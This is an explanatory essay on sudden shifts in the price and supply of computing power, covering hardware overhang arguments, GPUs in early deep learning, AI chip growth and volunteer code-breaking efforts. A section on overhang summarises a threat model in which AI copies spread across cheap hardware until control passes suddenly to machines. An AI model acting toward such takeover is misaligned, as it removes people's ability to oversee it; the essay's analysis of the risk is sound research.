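# Sudden Changes in the Price and Supply of Computing Power, and What They Made Possible

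## Computing power, its price and the idea of overhang

Computing power, usually called compute, is the amount of calculation that a task uses or that a stock of machines can supply. Its price has fallen for decades, but now and then a large amount of it becomes cheap, idle or newly usable within a short time, and people attempt work that had been out of reach. The best-known case is the use of video-game graphics cards for deep learning, the technique behind modern AI systems. Such episodes raise the question of whether sudden changes in the supply of compute caused jumps in what people achieved, or whether the jumps mostly had other causes. They also bear on AI policy. Some people who follow AI expect that a pause in its development would be followed by a jump, because chips would keep improving and accumulating during the pause, but others doubt it.

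### Compute and what a dollar buys

Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers that may have a fractional part. A chip's speed is how many of these operations it performs per second, written FLOP/s. AI models use compute at two stages, training and inference. Training produces the model: a program works through a very large body of examples and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Inference runs the finished model each time somebody gives it a question or a task.

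Training a model takes far more hardware than running one copy of it. A commenter on *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 post by AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI may develop, guessed that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 10,000 graphics processors to train and about eight to run. The commenter expected this gap to grow, because tripling a model's size triples the computing power needed to run it but multiplies the computing power needed to train it by nine, since developers normally increase the training data as well. If the guesses about GPT-4 are roughly right, the processors that trained it could then run more than a thousand copies of it.

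Price-performance is the computing speed that one dollar of hardware buys. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures it in FLOP/s per inflation-adjusted dollar and rates every chip on calculations with numbers precise to about seven digits. This keeps old and new chips comparable but leaves out the faster, less precise formats that newer chips often support.

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI hardware, handles the problem of precision differently. It multiplies each chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the numbers it is working on, adds up the results for all AI chips sold in a quarter, and divides by what buyers spent on them. By this measure, the performance a dollar bought grew about 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025 (90% interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. An earlier Epoch AI dataset gave longer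 doubling times, 2.46 years for graphics processors in general and 2.07 years for those used in machine learning. Part of the difference may come from the change in measure, so the shorter doubling time is only weak evidence that the trend has sped up.

Even the steady trend is uneven over short periods. Epoch AI found that price-performance grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, and then at a rate close to doubling every year as buyers moved to the Blackwell generation of chips from Nvidia, the dominant maker. This unevenness matters less over longer periods. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the company's P100 cost at its launch in 2016, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. These figures come from specification sheets, and real programs often get much less out of a chip. They also count chips when they are sold, although many are not yet running, and they price Google's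 and Amazon's in-house chips at roughly what those companies pay their manufacturers, which favors those chips in comparisons with Nvidia's.

### How supply changes suddenly

Usable compute can change abruptly in three ways. The price can fall much faster than the trend. Machines bought for one purpose can become usable for another, usually because somebody writes the software. Or a restriction can end, such as a company policy, law or treaty that had kept people from using hardware they already had or could easily have bought.

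How quickly effects follow depends on which of these changes has happened. A lower price helps only those who can get deliveries, and the supply of compute can be tight even while its price-performance is improving. In the spring of 2026, *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that leading AI developers feared they had spent too little on compute or had failed to secure enough electricity, chips and data-centre leases. Repurposing can be faster because the machines and factories already exist. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Newman, 2026) points out that graphics chips did huge numbers of numerical calculations for video games, so developers could easily use them to train language models. Semiconductor plants could also shift capacity from other chips to make more of them. The end of a restriction may release hardware and working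 software at once, which is why the debate about pauses concentrates on it.

### Measuring a jump

How surprising a tenfold improvement is depends on how fast things were improving before. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* therefore measures a jump in years. It takes the progress between the last data point and the new one, calculates how many years that progress would have taken at the earlier rate, and subtracts the years that actually passed. In its example, a quantity that had been growing by two units a year stands at 600, and five years later a new development brings it to 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

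Compute grows exponentially, so the sum needs logarithms:

size of jump in years = doubling time × log₂(new value ÷ old value) − years elapsed

If price-performance doubles every two years, a sudden tenfold leap equals about 3.32 doublings, or about 6.6 years of progress. If a year had passed since the previous data point, the discontinuity would be 5.6 years. The result depends heavily on the baseline trend. The same leap equals less than six years of progress on Epoch AI's latest trend, and more than eight on its older figure for graphics processors in general.

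None of these would appear in the results, because AI Impacts reports only jumps equal to ten years or more of progress at the previous rate, and describes those of a hundred years or more as large. On a trend that doubles every two years, a ten-year jump is 32-fold and a hundred-year jump is about a million-billionfold. A change that transforms a fast-moving field like computing can therefore fall well short of the ten-year threshold, while one ambitious project can pass it in a field like bridge-building, where records used to rise slowly.

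AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) found at least one jump of ten years or more in 20 of 38 technological trends. Ten events produced jumps of over a century that AI Impacts also judged to be robust, meaning that they clearly departed from a well-established trend. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that made graphics cards famous in AI, did not produce a ten-year jump in the error rates examined, although the earlier trend was based on only two years of competition data. Because AI Impacts looked for trends likely to contain jumps, it treats its frequencies as a loose upper limit for similar technologies.

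AI Impacts' results also depend on which quantity it measures and which curve it expects progress to follow, and other researchers might choose differently. The tonnage of Royal Navy battleships shows eleven jumps of ten years or more if the expected curve is linear or exponential, but none if it is hyperbolic, a curve that steepens faster than an exponential. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy released per unit of weight. On weak evidence, AI Impacts found no clear advance in energy per dollar. Anyone who claims that a supply shock caused a jump in AI has to specify which quantity jumped and relative to which curve.

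AI Impacts measures discontinuities against the past trend, so it would not count one if nothing improved for a century and then all the expected progress arrived at once. The method therefore misses the kind of jump that critics of a pause worry about. If any measure of capability that had been doubling every two years stalled for three years and then returned immediately to its trend, it would rise 2.8-fold overnight, but the discontinuity would be zero. Judging the critics' worry requires a separate measure, catch-up, which is how much of the lost ground people recover after a stoppage and how fast.

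### Hardware waiting for software

This worry is called overhang, a term that first described something other than a pause. In October 2010 Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg gave a conference talk in Munich about a then-popular forecast. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) reports that several prominent writers on AI had reasoned that hardware more powerful than the human brain would be cheap within a few decades, that the software for human-level AI would probably follow within two decades of that, and that such AI would therefore probably exist before 2060. Critics usually attacked the middle step, because having fast machines does not mean knowing how to program them.

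Shulman and Sandberg asked what would follow if the critics were right, and Sandberg (2010) summarized their argument in a personal blog post, *Why early singularities are softer*. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will appear as soon as some well-funded project can barely afford to run it. There will be little spare computing power for more copies, so the supply of hardware will at first limit the speed of any intelligence explosion (rapid growth in AI capability driven by AI systems doing AI research). If software is the bottleneck, hardware keeps improving for years after it has become good enough. By the time somebody finds the missing idea, there is a surplus of computing power, or "hardware overhang", and the hardware's owners can immediately run many copies of the AI, or very fast ones. Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early and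 fairly gradual transition, while pessimists should expect a late and abrupt one, and that a late but smooth transition is hard to defend.

The size of such an overhang depends on how late the software arrives. If price-performance doubles every two years and the software arrives twenty years after the hardware was ready, the money needed to run one copy at the start of that period will pay for about a thousand copies at the end.

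Sandberg had some evidence that software was the tighter constraint. Hardware capacity had grown about a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved nearly as much. Sandberg's explanation was that ten thousand researchers probably cannot do in one year what a thousand do in ten, because each experiment has to wait for the result of the last. But Sandberg also granted that better hardware had brought some amazing improvements in areas such as chess and computer vision. Results since 2010 make that concession look more important than it did then.

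Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon took up the idea under the name "computing overhang" in a 2012 chapter, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. In *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), Muehlhauser and Bostrom listed it as one of two reasons control might pass suddenly from humans to machines; the other was self-improving AI. They wrote that once the AI software existed, its users could copy it across all the cheap hardware until AIs outnumbered people, with each AI perhaps thinking thousands or millions of times faster than a human.

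The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument to its widest audience in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter summary written for an online reading group, Bostrom modelled the growth of machine intelligence as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. Spare hardware lowers the difficulty, since a project can expand many times over just by buying machines. *Superintelligence 27*, a later summary from the same group, reports Bostrom's conclusion that faster hardware progress means a larger overhang when machine intelligence arrives, and so a faster intelligence explosion. That would leave less time to respond and give small and possibly careless projects a better chance.

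A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* doubted that so much useful hardware would be left unused. If computing power is cheap and can partly replace clever software, the commenter argued, developers will use it on the way to human-level AI and have little left over when they get there. Another reader replied that the decisive method might not work at all until it suddenly did, but admitted that the sudden success would then need an explanation other than spare hardware. Events have so far supported the commenter on training, since developers who worry that they bought too few chips do not have a large reserve. There is a surplus for inference, however, because the hardware a company gathers to train a model can run a great many copies of it on the day training ends. This surplus can arise without a long wait for a missing idea. Sandberg's argument omitted it from the hardware-limited case,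 in which the first AI uses nearly all the computing power its makers can afford.

### Hardware behind a restriction

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses the term in its original sense, a situation in which there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time the software for them exists. Some people took this as a reason to hurry AI development. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts their argument that if AI always used a sizable share of the world's computing power, it could advance only gradually, and people would have time to adapt. The page rejects the conclusion as suicidal, arguing that nobody is close to knowing how to make such systems safe.

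By then the word had a second use. In *Taboo "compute overhang"*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2023) describes asking friends what the term meant. Their answers differed, and the most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. Stein-Perlman thought this useless as a definition, because with arbitrarily good methods very little hardware would be enough, and suggested defining overhang as how much developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. Later that year, Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* applied this to a legal limit on training compute, defining the overhang as the capability the leading companies could quickly add if they wanted to and the rules allowed it.

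Both uses describe a gap between what people are doing and what existing hardware would allow, but different things close it. In Shulman and Sandberg's version, people lack an idea, and nobody can schedule its arrival. Under a ceiling on training, they lack permission, which a government can withdraw or restore on a known date. The two versions can also point to opposite policies. Slower progress in chips shrinks the reserve of computing power that a late breakthrough could draw on, and Sandberg briefly considered slowing it deliberately before asking who would want to. A ceiling on training that doesn't restrict chipmakers lets the reserve grow. If performance per dollar rises 49% a year, each dollar would buy about 3.3 times as much performance after three years under a fixed ceiling, before counting any increase in budgets.

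People disagree about how much of that would turn into sudden progress. Stein-Perlman described two simple possibilities. Developers might jump at once to the level they would have reached without the ceiling, or they might carry on at the old pace from where they stopped, in which case the pause would delay them by its full length. Stein-Perlman expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two, did not know where, and doubted that history offered a really good analogue.

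## How cheap graphics cards changed deep learning

Between 2004 and 2013 a handful of research groups moved neural networks from ordinary processors to graphics cards designed for video games. In 2012 a network trained on two of these cards won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and most of the field soon adopted its approach. The result depended heavily on the cards, but their performance for the price had been improving steadily for years. It also required new software, an unusually large collection of labelled photographs and several improvements in training.

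### Neural networks as matrix multiplication

A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, in a series of layers. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe a neuron's work as a weighted sum. The neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products, and passes the total through a fixed function to get its output. With three inputs, the total is

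total = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃

Training consists of adjusting the weights.

Suppose each of a layer's m neurons receives the same n inputs. The layer then has m × n weights, which a programmer can write as a matrix W (a grid of numbers) with one row per neuron. Multiplying W by the list of inputs gives every neuron's total at once. If the programmer sends B examples through together, the inputs form a second matrix X with B columns, and the product WX takes about 2 × m × n × B operations. Training needs two more products of about the same size, one to carry the errors back to the previous layer and one to work out how each weight should change. The remaining arithmetic is small by comparison.

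Networks for images are often convolutional, which means they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. They have fewer weights to store but still need a lot of arithmetic, which programmers can also rearrange as matrix multiplication.

This work suits a graphics card because no entry in the product depends on any other. In one early experiment, a layer had 4,096 inputs and 11,008 neurons, or about 45 million weights, and the researchers processed 192 examples at a time. Calculating one product took roughly 17 billion operations and produced about two million entries. In principle, two million processors could each have calculated one entry at the same time.

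### Chips built for games

Drawing a scene in a video game is a similar job. Dozens of times a second, the computer runs much the same short calculation on each of a million or more pixels to find its color. Graphics processors (GPUs) therefore have many simple cores that work side by side. The Nvidia GTX 280, a gaming card from 2008, had 240. Ordinary processors (CPUs) have a few complicated cores and use much of their area for control circuits and caches (small stores of fast memory). This design suits programs in which each step depends on the last. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that it suited neural networks very badly, because a CPU has to move data to and from memory through a single narrow channel, which large matrix multiplications quickly fill.

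Researchers noticed early on that graphics and neural networks require similar calculations. Oh and Jung (2004) ran a small network about 20 times faster on a graphics card, and Chellapilla and colleagues (2006) trained convolutional networks three to four times faster. But graphics cards at that time accepted only graphics, so programmers had to store their numbers as if they were images and write their calculations as if they were shading a surface.

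In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, which let programmers write general programs for its cards in a version of the programming language C. The programmer divides a job into blocks and each block into threads, and a thread may handle a single entry of a matrix. The threads within a block share a small amount of very fast memory. Nvidia also supplied ready-made routines for matrix multiplication, so researchers didn't have to write the hardest part themselves.

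CUDA ran on cards that Nvidia had been selling since late 2006, and many potential users already had one. It didn't run on older cards, which lacked the more general cores of Nvidia's redesigned chips. The change of 2007 was therefore partly a change in hardware, but hardware prices didn't change suddenly.

### The experiments before 2012

Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, worked out how to use CUDA to train large networks that learned patterns from unlabelled images. Training a network with tens of millions of weights could take weeks on a CPU, so most researchers used far smaller ones. Raina and colleagues wanted 100 million weights, while the four recent networks they listed for comparison had between 1.6 and 3.8 million.

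Their main difficulty was moving data. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds on their card, but the multiplication itself took only 0.5% of that time. The rest was spent copying numbers between the computer's memory and the card's. They solved this by keeping the weights permanently on the card and sending training examples in large batches.

They then compared a GTX 280 with the dual-core CPU in the same machine, which ran highly optimized code. The card was 13 times faster on the smallest network and 73 times faster on the largest, which had 45 million weights. On the largest network, the card processed a million examples in 29 minutes, while the CPU needed about 35 hours. Training time for a four-layer network of about 100 million weights fell from several weeks to around a day. The gain depended heavily on the type of calculation. For networks in which each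 neuron took input from a single patch of the image, the card was only about ten times faster because the matrices were smaller. For sparse coding, a different learning method, it was 5 to 15 times faster.

These are all measurements of speed. Raina and colleagues expected larger networks to perform better but did not test whether theirs did. The first strong evidence that larger networks perform better came from the Swiss institute IDSIA, in work on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. According to *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011), nobody else had substantially improved the MNIST record of 0.4% errors for seven years. In 2010 the group reached 0.35% with a plain network of a kind that had existed since the 1980s. The network had about 12 million weights and trained for nearly five days on a GTX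 280 graphics card, which ran it up to 40 times faster than a CPU.

The new network made about 35 mistakes on MNIST's 10,000 test digits, compared with 40 for the old record-holder. The group's method was more important than this small improvement. The group added neurons and layers and trained the network on a constant supply of slightly distorted copies of the training digits, while the earlier record-holders had used more complex methods. This is fairly good evidence that a lack of computing power had been holding back an old idea, at least on a small and simple task.

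In 2011 the same group's convolutional networks produced the best published results on two object-recognition benchmarks. Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) then combined several networks in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*. Their system came close to human accuracy on digits and made about half as many mistakes as people did on traffic signs. They published this in February 2012, months before that year's better-known contest result.

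### AlexNet

That contest was the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. For each new photograph a program could make five guesses, and the judges counted an error if none of them was right. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto built the 2012 winner, a convolutional network later known as AlexNet. It had about 60 million weights in eight layers. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

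The network was too large for the memory of a single gaming card, so Krizhevsky split it between two GTX 580s with three gigabytes each. Training one network took five to six days, but the winning entry averaged the predictions of seven, two of which had first trained on additional ImageNet pictures. The other five, averaged without those two, had an error rate of 16.4%. Winning therefore took several times as much computing as in the usual story of two cards and one week, although a university group could still afford it.

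Other researchers quickly adopted deep learning. Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?*, a blog post that plots the contest results, shows that only one or two entries used deep learning in 2012 and almost all did a year later. Competitors could switch this fast partly because they could buy the equipment in shops.

### Matching Google with three machines

In the same year, Google had shown that neural networks could also grow without graphics cards. Le (2012) observed that researchers usually shrank their datasets and models to finish training in a practical time, and that this prevented the networks from learning high-level features such as faces. Google instead trained a network with over a billion weights for a few days on 1,000 machines, with 16,000 CPU cores in total. The training images were frames from YouTube videos, and although they were unlabelled, some of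 the network's neurons came to respond specifically to faces or cats.

A year later Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, repeated the main result with three servers, each holding four GTX 680 gaming cards. They trained a network of about 1.8 billion weights on 10 million YouTube thumbnails in a couple of days. Its best face-detecting neuron classified 88.2% of test images correctly, against 64.7% for guessing, and its best cat-detecting neuron was correct on 73.0%. Hooker's essay lists the equipment as two CPU cores and four GPUs, but the three machines had 24 CPU cores and twelve GPUs in total.

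Google used about 333 times as many machines as Coates and colleagues, who did not publish prices. The ratio of costs is therefore uncertain, but it must have been smaller, since a server with four graphics cards and a fast network connection costs more than a plain one. If each of Coates and colleagues' servers cost five times as much as one of Google's, Google's machines cost about 67 times as much in total. If each cost ten times as much, Google's total was about 33 times as high.

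Faster chips explain only part of this. With well-written code, each card performed about a trillion operations a second, or about 12 trillion for all twelve. Google's 16,000 cores could have matched that at 750 million operations a second each, a small fraction of what a server core could do by then. Google's machines probably spent much of their time waiting for data from one another. Coates and colleagues describe the same problem in clusters of graphics cards. A card could calculate a set of weight changes in milliseconds, but sending them to another machine over an ordinary office network took at least eight seconds. The team bought Infiniband, a much faster connection, and divided each network among the cards so that less data had to travel.

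They also changed the network to suit the hardware. Their first program ran at 300 billion operations a second on cards capable of more than a trillion. They then grouped the neurons into blocks in which every neuron took input from the same part of the image. This turned the work into ordinary dense matrix multiplication and raised the speed to between 700 and 900 billion operations a second.

In the paper's last experiment, Coates and colleagues used 16 servers to train a network of 11 billion weights in about three days. It did worse than the smaller network, scoring 86.5% on faces and 69.4% on cats, and they concluded that networks of this size might need new algorithms. In this line of research, cheap hardware had already outpaced researchers' knowledge of how to use it, a situation that Shulman and Sandberg had called an overhang three years earlier.

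### Price, software, data and methods

On the long-run trend, the price-performance of graphics cards rose roughly fourfold in the five years between CUDA and AlexNet, with no sudden collapse in price before any of these results. Moving a suitable program from a CPU to a card made it ten to seventy times faster at once, on a machine the researcher might already own. So for an individual research group, the shock came mostly from being able to use the cards. The steady fall in price had already put powerful chips into ordinary computers, and gamers had paid for nearly all of that development.

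CUDA took years to affect image recognition. Raina and colleagues published their speed-ups two years after its release, and AlexNet won the ImageNet contest three years after that. Part of the delay was the time people needed to learn the system and write good code, but they also needed more data. A network with 60 million weights can memorize a small collection of pictures and then fail on new ones. ImageNet appeared only in 2009, and its contest began in 2010. If CUDA had come out five years earlier, researchers would have had fast networks for digits and other small tasks but no public collection of photographs on ImageNet's scale.

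The contest is a partial test of these explanations, because every entrant in 2012 had the same photographs and could have bought the same cards. Neither the data nor the price of hardware can therefore explain why the winning team finished eleven percentage points ahead of the next. Its lead came from its choice of method and from Krizhevsky's code, which made that method practical on gaming cards. But the contest can't show how well the same method would have done with a tenth of the photographs, or on a CPU. Training AlexNet once took about 11 card-days. At Raina's speed-ups of ten to seventy times, the same training would have taken, very roughly, between four months and two years on a dual-core machine, which is too slow for any research group to have tried many designs.

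Better training techniques also contributed, though some reduced the computation needed and others increased it. The Toronto team used a simple function for its neurons, which outputs zero whenever a neuron's total input is negative. In a test on a smaller network, this reached the same training error about six times faster than the usual function, a speedup comparable to a new generation or two of cards. Another technique, dropout, randomly switches off half the neurons in some layers at each training step, so that the network cannot rely on particular combinations of them. It reduced memorization but roughly doubled the number of training steps, which would have given researchers with slow machines good reason to avoid it.

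It is hard to divide the credit for deep learning's progress between hardware and ideas. Brundage (2015) points out in *Modeling Progress in AI* that faster hardware improves the performance of existing programs and also lets researchers run more experiments, so they find better methods sooner. Dropout can't be credited entirely to human ingenuity, because graphics cards let Krizhevsky and others test it within a week. The cards can't account for all of AlexNet's lead either, since other teams could have bought them.

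Hooker gives hardware a larger role. She calls it a "hardware lottery" when a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Her main example is deep learning. Researchers had the method for training layered networks by the 1980s at the latest, and LeCun and colleagues combined it with convolution in 1989, but the field did not widely accept deep networks until more than twenty years later. She attributes the delay largely to CPUs. Engineers built special chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but without a mass market they could not afford to keep improving them. Gamers later created a mass market for graphics cards, which happened to suit neural networks too.

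Hooker adds that there was also a software lottery. LISP and Prolog, the favored languages of AI research, worked well for logical rules but were clumsy for neural networks, and convenient tools for networks became common only in the 2000s. This fits the history of CUDA well. It also weakens any explanation based on chips alone, as does Hooker's principle that a breakthrough can fail if any one ingredient is missing.

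Hooker's strongest claim, that it "simply wasn't possible" to train networks with multiple layers on CPUs, goes too far. LeCun's network learned to read handwritten postal codes on the computers of 1989, and Google trained its nine-layer network on CPUs in 2012. With enough machines, a rich company could probably have produced something like AlexNet without any graphics cards. The cards changed who could do this work and how early, allowing a small group to make the decisive demonstration before a company spent a fortune on it. Hooker concedes that it is hard to say whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, but the Google experiment gives at least a partial answer for deep learning.

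### How large the jump was

AlexNet was about three years ahead of the earlier trend, short of the ten-year jump that AI Impacts looks for. The best error rate in the contest was 28.2% in 2010, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, and 25.8% in 2011, a fall of 2.4 percentage points. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* uses the 16.4% figure for AlexNet, from the networks trained without additional pictures. That is a further fall of 9.4 points in one year, which would have taken almost four years at the earlier rate.

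Raw percentages may not be the best scale, because cutting an error rate from 2% to 1% is probably harder than cutting it from 50% to 49%. AI Impacts therefore repeated the calculation with the logarithm of the error rate, which gave four years, and with its reciprocal, which gave six. Using the winning entry's 15.3% instead would raise the three results to about three, five and seven years.

However, the earlier trend is based on a single step between two contests, and AI Impacts acknowledges that the shape of the curve before AlexNet is completely ambiguous. The 2012 runner-up did slightly worse than the 2011 winner. If those two results were used as the trend for older methods, there would be no progress to extrapolate, and AlexNet's lead would equal an unlimited number of years of progress. A longer record of the same task might have shown a much larger jump, or a smaller one.

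The computing speed available to one researcher followed a different pattern. Raina's best speed-up, 73-fold, equals about 6.2 doublings. If each doubling takes two and a half years, that is about 15 years of progress, available to anybody who installed a card and rewrote the program. Even if the card doubled the price of the machine, the gain per dollar equalled about 13 years of progress. For the less suitable networks, the tenfold speed-up equalled eight years, or less than six after allowing for the same extra cost. These figures reflect a change of processor, not a change in the market, and some researchers had obtained part of the gain before 2007. Still, they suggest that the supply of usable computing jumped further than the results did, since a many-fold increase in speed reduced error by about 40%.

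### The games industry as an overhang

In *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (May 2026), Steve Newman, who writes about the AI industry, argued that when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, decades of unrelated business had left several resources ready for AI to use. Chip companies were making close to 100 million graphics processors a year, mostly for games, in factories that could switch to AI chips. Huge amounts of text were already digital, and most office work was already done on computers, where software could take it over. Newman compared this to the early 1990s, when computers, modems and telephone lines were already in place and the World Wide Web spread very quickly.

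Newman wrote that one result of this overhang was a thousandfold increase in the world's AI computing capacity since the beginning of 2022, a period his chart's caption gives as three and a half years. The figure is almost certainly too high. In the same post, he wrote that capacity doubles every seven months, which would make the increase 64-fold over that period. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* gives Epoch AI's estimate as 3.3-fold growth a year, or about 65-fold over the same period. Epoch AI has also estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips, including those sold in earlier years, grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019, which would make the increase only 18-fold. Even if Newman meant the whole period from the beginning of 2022 to his post, doubling every seven months would give about 180-fold growth.

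The error most likely comes from how such charts add up sales. A chart of all chips sold since the start of 2022 begins with a single quarter's sales and leaves out everything buyers already owned, so its first bar is far too small. If quarterly sales grew 3.3-fold a year, the running total would be about 250 times the first bar by the fifteenth quarter, while quarterly sales would have risen only 65-fold. That explains much of the gap but not all of it. A thousandfold rise is also implausible because it implies too small a stock in early 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. If that were a thousand times the early 2022 stock, the world would have had the equivalent of only about 15,000 H100s at that time.

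Newman's argument still holds after this correction, because the timing of the growth supports it. Epoch AI found that the computing power added each quarter grew about sixfold during 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, and then about 2.5-fold a year. The industry could hardly have increased deliveries sixfold in a year if it had needed to build every factory from nothing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) attributes the surge to an investment boom that began with ChatGPT, so money was essential too. But without spare or convertible capacity, most of that money would have pushed up prices.

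This reserve differed in kind from the one Krizhevsky used. In 2012 a researcher could buy a finished gaming card and start work the same day. After 2022, AI companies mainly bought new chips designed for data centres. The estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* cover only dedicated AI chips, so the hundreds of millions of cards in gamers' computers contribute nothing to the growth. The ability to design and manufacture such chips in large numbers carried over from games, along with the software that made them useful. This kind of reserve takes months or years to turn into working machines. Newman expects it to run out within a few years, as AI takes up most of the world's advanced chip production. He sees an early sign in the rental price of four-year-old H100s, which had been falling but has recently begun to rise sharply.

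## Prime numbers, code breaking and Bitcoin mining

Deep learning's hardware, data and methods all changed at about the same time, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the hardware. It is easier in code breaking, the search for large primes and Bitcoin mining, where people ran a largely settled method on more or faster machines and counted the output. New hardware usually produced results within months. But money, luck and better algorithms contributed more to some famous records than the machines did.

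### Factoring by email

In August 1977 *Scientific American* printed a challenge from the inventors of RSA, a widely used encryption system. They offered $100 to anyone who could read a message encrypted with a published 129-digit number, which required finding the number's two prime factors. Ron Rivest, one of the inventors, estimated that factoring a slightly smaller number would take 40 quadrillion years, even on a computer far faster than any that existed. A group of volunteers factored the 129-digit number in under eight months, between August 1993 and April 1994.

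In *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, Atkins, Graff and colleagues describe how they organized the work. They used the quadratic sieve, which looks for two different numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by the number being factored. For 91, the numbers 10 and 3 work, because 10² is 100, which leaves a remainder of 9, and 3² is also 9. Their difference, 7, and their sum, 13, are the factors of 91. Nobody can find such a pair directly for a number with 129 digits, so the program collects millions of partial clues, called relations, and then combines them.

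Each computer can look for relations independently of the others. About 600 people ran the program on more than 1,600 machines, mostly overnight and at weekends, and emailed the results to a collection point at MIT. They supplied about 80% of the 8.4 million relations, and several MasPar parallel computers supplied the rest. This stage took just under 220 days, whereas one good workstation would have needed about 120 years.

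The final stage was harder to divide among computers. The relations formed a grid of zeros and ones that filled more than four gigabytes, and a single wrong digit could have ruined the whole computation. One MasPar computer with about 16,000 processors completed this stage in 45 hours.

Better algorithms, rather than the volunteers' computers, explain why Rivest's forecast was so wrong. Atkins and colleagues put the total work at 4,000 to 6,000 mips years, where one mips year is a year's work for a machine that performs a million instructions a second. That is an average of roughly 8,000 mips over 220 days. They rated Rivest's imaginary computer at about 3 million mips, so the volunteers had less than a three-hundredth of the power he had assumed.

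The extra machines account for a smaller advance. The quadratic sieve had recently factored a 120-digit number in about 825 mips years, so the nine extra digits took five to seven times as much computing. Atkins and colleagues estimated that the Internet had at least 3 million computers by October 1994, which could in principle have done the job in three hours. They thought they could realistically recruit 100,000, enough to threaten the 512-bit keys (about 155 digits) then in common use. Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys* lists a later team that needed far fewer, factoring a 512-bit number in about seven months with 292 machines and a Cray supercomputer. That team had faster computers and also used a newer algorithm, the number field sieve.

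### A machine for trying every key

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, scrambles data with a key of 56 binary digits. There are about 72 quadrillion possible keys, and the simplest attack is to try them one after another. In January 1997 the company RSA offered $10,000 for the key to a DES message, and it held three more contests like it over the next two years.

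*A Brute Force Search of DES Keyspace* (Curtin and Dolske, 1998) describes the volunteer project that won the first contest. A central computer handed out blocks of keys, each about half an hour's work, and the volunteers' machines tried them in their idle time. The project grew from fewer than 1,000 machines a day in early April to nearly 14,000 at its peak. Another volunteer group, distributed.net, won the second contest with tens of thousands of computers, according to EFF's *Cracking DES*.

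The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, won the third prize with a single machine, which it built to rebut US officials who had told Congress that breaking DES was impractical. One official testified in 1998 that the first contest had taken 14,000 Pentium-class computers more than four months, and that the FBI had no such resources. EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998) describes a machine with about 1,500 custom chips. Each chip had roughly 25 small circuits, and each circuit tried 2.5 million keys a second. The machine found the key in 56 hours. The project cost under $250,000, with $80,000 budgeted for design and testing and $130,000 for parts.

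For the last contest the machine joined forces with distributed.net's volunteers, who by then had nearly 100,000 PCs, according to EFF (1999).

| Contest won | Searchers | Time taken | Highest speed (keys per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1997 | Volunteers, up to 14,000 machines a day | About three months | 7 billion |
| Early 1998 | distributed.net volunteers | 39 days | 34 billion |
| July 1998 | EFF's machine | 56 hours | 93 billion |
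| January 1999 | EFF's machine and distributed.net | 22 hours | 250 billion |

Much of the 17-fold drop from 39 days to 56 hours was luck. According to Clayton's figures, distributed.net had to try 88% of all the keys before it found the right one, while EFF's machine had to try only 25%. The machine's average speed was 4.7 times that of the volunteers.

Even EFF's speed was roughly on trend. The highest speed rose about fivefold in the eight months or so between the first two wins, and about 2.7-fold in the five months before EFF's win. Both increases amount to a doubling every three and a half months. The first came largely from recruiting more volunteers, and the second came from using EFF's machine instead of volunteers' computers.

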